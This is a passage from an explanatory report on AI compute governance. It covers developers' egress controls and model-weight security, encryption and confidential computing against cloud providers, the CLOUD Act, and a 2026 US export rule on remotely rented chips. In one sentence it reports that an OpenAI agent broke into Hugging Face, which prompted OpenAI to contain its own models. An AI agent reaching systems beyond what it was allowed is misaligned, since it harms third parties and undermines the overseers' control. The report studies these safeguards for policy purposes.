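Anthropic has described its own practice in the most detail. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary" egress controls as part of ASL-3, a new security standard with more than 100 measures. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. By February 2026, Anthropic listed the controls first among ten notable measures and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" model weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the egress limit and said the standard did not cover the most capable government attackers.

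The same ten measures appear in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them. The risk report also states that stricter customer checks make stealing a model's weights relatively more attractive, because they make it harder to copy the model's abilities through ordinary accounts.

An air gap goes further than an egress limit by removing every connection to outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to move some systems that answer requests into isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the physical security that would go with them.

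OpenAI had named egress controls among its defences before its agent broke into Hugging Face, as ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports. After the break-in it went further, mainly to contain its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it redesigned its research network so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. The redesign delayed work, and in August a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the stricter environment.

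### When the provider is the threat

The provider usually owns the equipment that enforces an egress limit on a rented cluster, so it can lift the limit. The limit also makes the customer more dependent on the provider. At 100 megabits per second, copying the 7-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example to another firm would take six and a half days instead of an hour and a half, so a customer given a week's notice of suspension would barely have time to move its work.

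Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that model weights are at most as secure as the provider that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, but it rents machines from large technology companies that also build competing models. If an executive at one of these companies approved a theft, that company's staff could physically access the servers.

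Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that its cloud environments had to meet the same ASL-3 standard as everything else. Anthropic requires outside hosts to use equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval for access. Habryka asked whether these controls would stop a provider's own executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that Anthropic had revised its policy in May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders". Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insiders" to include another company's employees.

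Habryka thought an attempt unlikely, at about 6% within a year, and an Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that executives would approve one. That seems reasonable, given the criminal penalties and the damage to a cloud business. But Anthropic interprets "insiders" in a way that means it never promised to protect its weights from the people who run its providers, while Habryka's interpretation is that it did promise this and was probably breaking the promise. A customer that wants this protection has to make sure the provider can't read the weights.

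### Who holds the key

Providers encrypt stored data by default and usually hold the key. The encryption protects a customer from someone who steals a disk, but not from the provider.

A customer can instead create a key and manage it through the provider's key service. The customer can revoke the key, but until then the provider's systems use it to decrypt the data. For more protection, the customer can keep the key on its own equipment, so that the provider has to request each use. The customer can also encrypt the data before uploading it and never share the key, which works well for backups.

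The difficulty comes when the customer wants to compute something. Training on scrambled data is far too slow to be practical, so the records have to become readable inside the rented machine. At that point the provider could copy them from memory, whoever holds the key to the disks. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, and works roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each processor.
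2. When a job starts, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the provider's software can't read.
3. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in that area.
4. The customer checks the chipmaker's signature and compares the software with what it expected.
5. If both are right, the customer sends the key to its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

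The customer now has to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider's software and most of its staff.

| Arrangement | What the provider loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Provider holds the key | Nothing | The ability to read, copy, delete and withhold the data |
| Customer holds the key on its own equipment | The ability to read stored data without the customer's help | The ability to read data while a rented machine processes it, and to delete or withhold it |
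| Confidential computing, with customer-held keys | The ability to read data in memory through its own software | The ability to delete or withhold the data, and to switch the machine off |

Under every arrangement, the provider can switch the machine off. It also has billing records, power meters and network records, so it can still count a customer's chips and make a reasonable guess at the type of workload.

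Confidential computing for AI chips still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of these protections, and a cloud provider has that access to all its servers.

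### Proving a fact without showing the model

A regulator could also use attestation to check things that billing records and power meters don't show. Suppose a law requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer and the regulator agree on a testing program, and the developer loads it into the protected area with the model. The program runs the test and releases only the result, with an attestation that the agreed program produced it. The provider can pass both to the regulator, and neither the provider nor the regulator reads the weights.

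The same method could show that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations, or that the model now in public use is the one that passed the test.

An attestation covers only the machines that produce it. A developer could prove that its Frankfurt cluster stayed below the threshold while training a larger model in Johor. The regulator also has to trust the program, so someone has to check it for errors and loopholes. Some facts are also hard for a program to check. Counting operations is simple, but to prove that 50 terabytes of training data contain nothing useful for making weapons, the program would have to recognise such material.

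As of late 2026, customers can rent machines with confidential computing, including ones with AI accelerators. Methods for proving facts about a large training run are much less advanced. In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those an international treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads and tamper-resistant hardware as unsolved problems. New chip features take years to develop, so a regulator that wants them by 2030 would have to approach chipmakers soon.

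By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype of a narrower tool, which checks whether the outputs of its working systems come from a particular set of weights. As part of the project, it began digitally signing all text passing between models and other software inside the company, and this has caught one harmless fault. But Anthropic is checking its own systems, and a regulator would want evidence that didn't depend on the developer's honesty.

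### The emails in Dublin

A provider that can read a customer's data still normally needs authority to give that data to a government. For American providers, the main law on this came out of a dispute over one email account.

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft customer's account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so nobody had to search anything in Ireland.

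A district court agreed with the government in 2014, and an appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law a month later, before the court ruled. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the new law, and the Supreme Court declared the dispute moot.

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. "Control" can include the legal right or practical ability to obtain data from someone else, so an American company may have to produce data that its Irish subsidiary stores. A European provider that does enough business in the United States may also be subject to the Act.

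Under the CLOUD Act, officials usually still need a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files, which requires them to show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. The Act did not give them a general right to look through foreign data centres, so an AI regulator couldn't use it to inspect every large training run.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure might break another country's law. But this procedure applies only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

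### Europe's rules against disclosure

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on criminal investigations. The regulation still allows data to be handed over on some other legal grounds. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds a similar rule for non-personal data held in the Union, such as industrial records and probably most model weights. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where this would conflict with European law.

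An American provider with a data centre in Frankfurt may receive an order from a US court that European law forbids it to obey. The US court can hold it in contempt for refusing, and European regulators can fine it for complying, by up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR.

In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened. Answers like this are one reason some European governments are moving to local clouds.

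### Disks in Frankfurt, keys in Munich

The drug company's choice of Frankfurt would do little to keep its records from American prosecutors. If the provider held the encryption key, a US warrant could require it to produce readable records from Frankfurt just as it could from Virginia. But if the company kept the only key on its own equipment in Munich, the provider could hand over only encrypted files, even from disks in Virginia. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. Prosecutors would then have to go to the company itself, probably with the help of the German authorities.

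This protection is weaker while the company trains its model, because the records are then readable in the rented machines' memory. The company would also need confidential computing, and would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Location still affects who can reach the machines. German police can enter a building in Frankfurt, and a German court can order the operator to preserve the disks or shut the machines down. Holding the encryption key doesn't help a customer that has lost access to its data. When Microsoft suspended services to the refiner Nayara, Nayara's data was intact. Holding the only key would have prevented Microsoft from reading the data, but it wouldn't have given Nayara access to it.

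## United States export rules for remotely rented chips

US export law restricts who may obtain advanced American chips. A company in Shenzhen can't freely buy them, but for years it could apparently rent them from a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Since November 2026, the US government has required a licence for such rentals above a certain size.

### Why renting escaped the chip controls

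Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical knowledge sent or passed on abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded that supplying cloud computing capacity was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

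BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Shenzhen company could therefore no longer avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were.

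But suppose a Malaysian company bought the chips for its own data centre and rented them to the Shenzhen company. The 2023 rule did not expressly address whether those chips were "for" the Shenzhen company, and most of the industry assumed they weren't. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced American AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but a Chinese company had less reason to deal with smugglers when it could rent the same chips nearby.

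### Selling a chip and renting it out

Egan and Heim, who proposed identity checks for the largest cloud customers, saw renting partly as a loophole. They also argued that cloud access could give a government finer control than chip sales, because a provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access.

Suppose a foreign company wants 1,000 H100 chips. If the chips run for five years at 40% of full speed, they will perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. A government that approves the sale permits all of that computing at once and can't reverse the decision. If the company instead rents the chips for 30 days, they will perform about 10^24 operations, and the government could reconsider each month. It could also allow a small rental and refuse a large one, or allow rentals to a hospital and end them if the hospital's usage began to resemble an AI laboratory's.

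This argument holds only if somebody measures the customer's use and is willing to end it. An American cloud company might do so at its government's request, but a Malaysian operator with a large Chinese tenant has strong reasons not to, and under the 2009 guidance it had no duty to tell BIS who the tenant was. The US government lost track of the chips after they were sold to Malaysia, whether or not the sale had needed its approval. In practice, it had neither the control over the buyer that a chip licence offers nor the control over the renter that Egan and Heim had in mind.

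### The threshold of 12 million

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply immediately while the agency accepts comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, at their direction. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Following a presidential order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it applies to the chips that AI companies already use.

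The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case. It can also write to a particular company and require a licence for specified goods or customers, even below the threshold.

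Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 this is:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also pass it, as would 223 B300s, which fit into four server racks. If BIS keeps the threshold unchanged, the rule will cover smaller rentals with each new generation of chips.

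TPP measures speed and does not account for how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% of full speed can perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to reach the European Union's threshold for the most powerful models, and its provider needs no licence under § 744.24. If the company instead rents 8,000 H100s for one day, the provider does need a licence, although the company performs only about one thirty-fifth as many operations.

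A limit on total operations would more directly address BIS's concern, the training and running of advanced models. But a capacity limit is much easier to apply, because the provider can check it against its own inventory before the customer runs anything. Compute accounting gives a total only once the work is under way.

### Two sites with 400 chips each

The rule counts chips at one data centre or across "linked data centers". BIS defines these as facilities whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and the link can be purely digital.

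Suppose an operator rents out 400 H100s at a site in Johor and 400 more at a site on the Indonesian island of Batam, all to companies headquartered in Shenzhen. Each site provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold. Together they provide 12,665,600 TPP, which exceeds it. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on how the sites work together and, perhaps, on how many customers there are.

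| Customers | Sites not linked | Sites linked |
|---|---|---|
| One Shenzhen company rents all 800 chips | No licence: about 6.3 million TPP at each site | Licence: about 12.7 million TPP |
| Two unrelated Shenzhen companies rent 400 chips each | No licence | Licence only if BIS adds the two customers together |

The single customer could avoid the licence requirement by giving up 43 chips. The operator could also separate the sites so that neither can take over the other's work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

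It isn't always obvious whether two sites count as linked. A network connection between them can't be enough, because every data centre is connected to the internet. A shared management layer that moves jobs between the sites probably is enough. The answer is less clear if the operator keeps the sites separate but a customer's software spreads one training run across both, and the operator may not know this is happening.

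The lower right cell of the table reflects a gap in the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether an operator has to add together the computing power for separate restricted customers. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "a" restricted company, which suggests a separate count for each. BIS writes "an entity" in one part of the preamble and "companies" in another.

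The plural "companies" in § 744.24, as the law firms report the wording, favours adding together the chips rented to all of them. Another reason to add them together is that, if each company were counted separately, the operator of a single building could rent 700 H100s to each of twenty Chinese companies, 14,000 in total, and never need a licence. On the other hand, twenty unrelated companies with 700 chips each can't train one very large model, and BIS says it is trying to prevent large models. Until BIS clarifies the point, counting the total is the safer choice for an operator.

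On either reading, the count includes only chips at one operator's linked sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in total. They would be little use for a single big training run, which needs fast links between chips, but the company could use them to answer users' questions or run many smaller experiments.

### Headquarters and ownership

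The licence requirement depends on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered, so a Singapore company with a Beijing parent is a restricted customer even if it has never employed anyone in China.

BIS also expects data centres to check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, because companies can move their headquarters or sell a subsidiary. According to the preamble, quoted in National Law Review, this is to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

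The check is therefore wider than the basic test for a licence. Suppose an AI company has its headquarters and all its staff in Singapore, and a Beijing investment fund owns 30% of it and appoints half the board. The fund may not be an "ultimate parent" in the ordinary sense, but a data centre would still have to find out about it. It is uncertain whether the company would then be restricted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) argues that BIS has stretched "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats companies owned or controlled from China as restricted. If these readings are right, the Singapore company may be restricted.

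According to BIS's preamble, the rule also covers a data centre that rents to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. The last condition is very broad. Suppose a Dutch firm runs a chatbot on 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia and sells subscriptions to a Chinese carmaker. The carmaker's questions occupy many of the chips for a few seconds each. A measure that adds up whole chips doesn't fit this use, so it is unclear whether the operator should count all 5,000, a small fraction of them, or none.

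The operator has no contract with the carmaker and can't see its questions. To find out about the carmaker, the operator has to ask the Dutch firm, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing rental contracts may not give the operator a right to an answer.

### What a seller is presumed to know

A chip seller violates § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. As in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, but a seller can still, to some extent, avoid learning how its chips will be used.

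BIS has tried to make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance of a restricted use when they haven't asked questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller is supposed to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to hand it over. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that counts as a "red flag", and the seller is presumed to know about a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale.

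This gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, because they need chips and their suppliers need the paperwork. Nvidia and the server makers therefore do much of the first checking for the US government. But a seller sees only what the data centre chooses to show it, and anonymous companies are easy to obtain, so an ownership chart from a data centre in Johor may prove little. A seller that checks a false chart in good faith has probably met its own duty, even though the Chinese company still gets the chips.

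### A new tenant for old chips

Most export controls apply at the border, but the duty under § 744.24 continues for as long as the chips are in use. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP of them to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator or owner needs a licence even though no chip has moved. This applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that took over the building years after someone else imported them.

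Suppliers that ship chips without a licence have to warn the recipient about this. Operators also can't rely on the usual exception for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so putting Nvidia chips into a server built in Taiwan doesn't exempt them from the rules.

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though it presumably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale notes that the rule also doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift.

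The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". BIS cannot remotely shut off machines in Johor, so it relies on the operator's need for more chips. The threat is serious for a company that plans to expand, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants and expects to sell the business in two years.

### Recommender systems

No licence is needed if restricted companies use the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos in an app. The definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

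This is the only part of § 744.24 that depends on what the customer is running. An operator can count chips from its inventory and look up a parent company in a register, but neither record shows whether 3,000 H100s are ranking videos or training a language model. The operator will usually have to rely on the customer's description.

The word "exclusively" also makes the exemption easy to lose. Suppose a Chinese video company uses 3,000 chips to rank videos and, at night, runs a caption-writing model on 100 of them. The whole arrangement would then apparently need a licence, because some of the computing power generates new content. A provider that monitored the chips closely might notice the night-time work, but might easily mistake it for another part of the ranking system.

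The rule relies mainly on identifying customers and counting chips. It uses observation of the workload only to exempt some customers, which is probably sensible because a typical provider can see so little. If the provider can't tell what a customer is running, the safe course is to apply for a licence. Under a rule that banned only language-model training, that uncertainty would have favoured the customer.

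### Chips in the United States

National Law Review notes that the text of § 744.24 doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, but the rule doesn't stop it from renting 10,000 in Virginia. It can still need other permissions to rent in the United States, for instance if it is under sanctions.

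The US government currently requires foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers, but doesn't require American providers to do the same for rentals within the United States. One argument for this difference is that American courts and investigators can reach American providers, and Egan and Heim preferred that Chinese customers rent from such providers. But their argument depended on identity checks, and the 2024 proposal to require those seems never to have become a rule.

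Chip sales to China itself raise a similar tension. A January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to buyers there. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to own H200s in Shanghai while its Malaysian cloud provider waited for a licence to rent it the same chips. In Shanghai, a Chinese firm would do the screening, and BIS would have much more trouble checking its work.

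### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers there to be an unacceptably high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to restricted buyers, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies, but BIS's summary names only the other five countries.

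Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence, as long as their suppliers report the shipments every month. A Malaysian company opening a data centre in Johor therefore needs permission for its first advanced chip, while an American cloud company there does not. Both must follow § 744.24 if they want Chinese tenants, since that section has no exception for American operators.

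BIS has also warned the governments concerned that it is watching for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, tougher chip licensing or a lower standing in the export control system. Malaysia now has a reason to care whether its data centres check who owns a Chinese tenant, though it can do little about the ownership itself.

The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. The framework would have divided the world into tiers with different limits on chip imports, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. A customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 advanced chips according to the White House at the time. The new threshold is less than half as high, but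 it counts access by restricted companies, whereas the old one counted deliveries to any customer.

BIS kept the provision that extends American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, most of the new rule would have no chips to cover. But BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced models. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad therefore no longer faces the prospect of a separate control on bringing the model back to China, though the provider that rents it the chips may need a licence for them.

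### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

In the preamble, BIS states that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters has always covered chips for a data centre where such an entity was the buyer behind the transaction or the "exclusive or primary" remote user, as well as chips sent to the entity itself. BIS defines an "exclusive or primary" user as one that uses more than half the total computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

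This older control works differently from § 744.24, because it depends on the customer's share of the data centre and has no minimum size.

| Data centre | What the Chinese company rents | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 chips, or 75% | Licence | No licence: about 4.7 million TPP |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 chips, or 20% | No licence | Licence: about 31.7 million TPP |

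The wording gives BIS's reading some support, because "for" is broader than "to". If a Chinese company orders an entire data centre through a Malaysian front company and is its only user, it is quite natural to say the chips are "for" the Chinese company. It is much less natural to say so if the operator bought the chips for general use and a Chinese tenant passed 50% two years later.

The history counts against BIS's claim that its October 2023 control covered these rentals. The agency had told the industry since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export. When it issued the control, it also asked the public how it should deal with rented infrastructure, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) records. BIS may have been asking only about rentals that the control didn't reach, but if it believed that it had just made the largest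 ones illegal, it said surprisingly little about it. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable", but they seem weaker than that word suggests.

The dispute makes it hard for an operator in Johor to decide whether to disclose a rental from 2024. Disclosing it would mean admitting to something that may never have been a violation. But if the operator stays silent and BIS turns out to be right, it loses the credit that usually comes with disclosure, and it may also be applying to BIS for a licence to continue the same rental.

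### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, re-export and transfer of goods and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this authority clearly covers a foreign company that uses chips it already owns to provide a service. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the agency power over remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law.

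Some parts of the rule probably have a stronger legal basis than others. When Nvidia ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, the shipment is an export, and BIS has long set conditions on what buyers do with exported goods. The legal basis is weaker when the chips have been in Johor for two years and the operator signs a new tenant. BIS then has to argue that a new use of the chips within Malaysia counts as a transfer. A court might accept that, since export law does treat some changes of use as transfers. But the court would also have to explain why the 2009 guidance, which dealt with the same service, was wrong.

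The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. Its purpose, according to a description quoted by WilmerHale, is to restrict "foreign adversaries' ability to access technologies, including AI chips, remotely". The Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, without having to argue that a new tenant amounts to a transfer of chips. It might also let BIS regulate rentals of chips in the United States to customers abroad.

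The bill would not decide whether the 2024 rentals were legal. If anything, it helps the operators' case, because they can ask why Congress was considering a new power that BIS claims to have used since 2023. Lawmakers sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so this argument isn't conclusive.

### Nvidia's limits and the first reactions

Nvidia previously barred cloud companies from renting more than half their chips to Chinese customers, the same share BIS now uses to interpret the 2023 control. Chip sellers have more recently warned against renting Chinese firms any capacity, which goes much further than the law requires. Under § 744.24, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence if that company isn't its main customer, and it can apply for a licence to rent more.

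A supplier has good reasons to be stricter than the rule requires. It can't verify every tenant's ownership, it is presumed to know of a violation if a data centre won't answer its questions, and it loses little by selling to someone else while chips are scarce. As a result, a small Chinese company with a lawful use for 50 chips may find no one willing to rent them to it, and it would have no agency to appeal to.

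The effects on Chinese companies such as Tencent depend on how many licences BIS grants, and the rule may still change. Morrison Foerster urges companies to address the threshold and the method of counting in their comments to BIS. Comments are due on 19 January, four weeks before existing data centres must have licences. An operator may therefore have to decide whether to keep its Chinese tenants before it learns whether BIS counts them separately or together.

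## Whether control by providers can enforce AI rules

The US export rule of November 2026 requires data centres abroad to identify their large customers. To enforce a rule on how companies train or use AI, the regulator would also need to learn what those customers run, and would need someone to stop the ones who break the rule.

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for giving this work to providers. They propose four roles:

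| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models, data and buildings from theft and attack | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with large resources |
| Record keeping | Keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing they use | Highly feasible |
| Verifying | Checks who a customer is, what type of work it runs and how much | Likely feasible for large customers, except for details that require reading code or data |
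| Enforcing | Refuses, limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The roles proposed for cloud providers would supplement rules on AI developers and apply only to the few customers able to build the most advanced models. Providers would keep most records private, but would give them to officials when the law required it, for instance in response to a warrant or when a customer began a very large training run.

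Securing mainly protects customers from thieves. As a way to enforce rules against customers, the proposal rests on six premises:

1. The AI that the rules are aimed at needs large amounts of computing power.
2. Developers rent enough of that power from a small number of providers.
3. Providers can tell which customers and workloads matter.
4. Providers can stop them.
5. Providers will stop them when the rules require it.
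6. A customer that one provider stops can't easily go elsewhere.

The argument works only if all six conditions hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 26%. In practice the failures probably tend to occur together, because a developer that hides behind a front company is also more likely to divide its work among several providers.

### How much computing power a model needs

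The leading developers need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours.

But a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, and developers with far less computing power stay fairly close to the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Chips also improve, and have historically provided about 30% more computing per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's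 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Some of the efficiency of DeepSeek and MiniMax may come from training on other companies' models. Anthropic has accused both of training on answers from Claude. A developer that learns from someone else's finished model avoids part of the cost of building its own, and its cloud bill won't include the computing that went into the original.

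If training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that number halves every year, it would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A regulator would have to lower its threshold to keep covering that ability. Ansari cites a proposal to instead raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months. The higher threshold would keep the rule focused on the leaders.

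Training thresholds also miss much of what developers now use computing power for. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for research and training and about half for inference. In 2024, most of the computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern continued into 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power.

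Some of the work after the main training run doesn't need one big cluster either. In reinforcement learning, many machines can write practice answers while a smaller group updates the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a model that the company Prime Intellect improved this way with over 800 machines or groups of machines connected by the internet. Writing the answers took four times as much computing as updating the model.

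The first premise therefore holds for rules that target whoever leads the field, but it weakens every year for rules that target a fixed level of danger.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

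The 29% of computing power outside the big five is still a large amount, even though five companies seem few enough for a regulator to deal with. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so nearly 6 million belonged to someone other than the big five. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% of full speed. Many of the 6 million are in China, in small clusters, or already in use, but a developer that the big five refused would need only about one in 180 of the 6 million.

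Regulators also can't learn much about who rents chips from who owns them. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 and shows where each developer gets its chips, based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents nearly all, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
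| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own company |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that rent their machines, have about 48% of the total. For the rest, the developer and the owner of the machines are essentially the same company, so no independent provider can check on the developer or cut it off. One of these companies, Meta, has no cloud business.

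Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own machines, but they recognise that these companies have a strong incentive to report falsely. They worry similarly about providers that invest in their customers, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Their remedies include protection for whistleblowers, direct inspection, licences for large data centres and a register of advanced chip sales. These may well work, but a government that sends its own inspectors into Google's data centres is regulating Google directly, which is a different policy from using a provider as a go-between.

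Developers can also become providers. In 2026 SpaceXAI, a developer with its own data centres, agreed to rent all of one, Colossus 1, and part of another to its rival Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

### Whether providers will act

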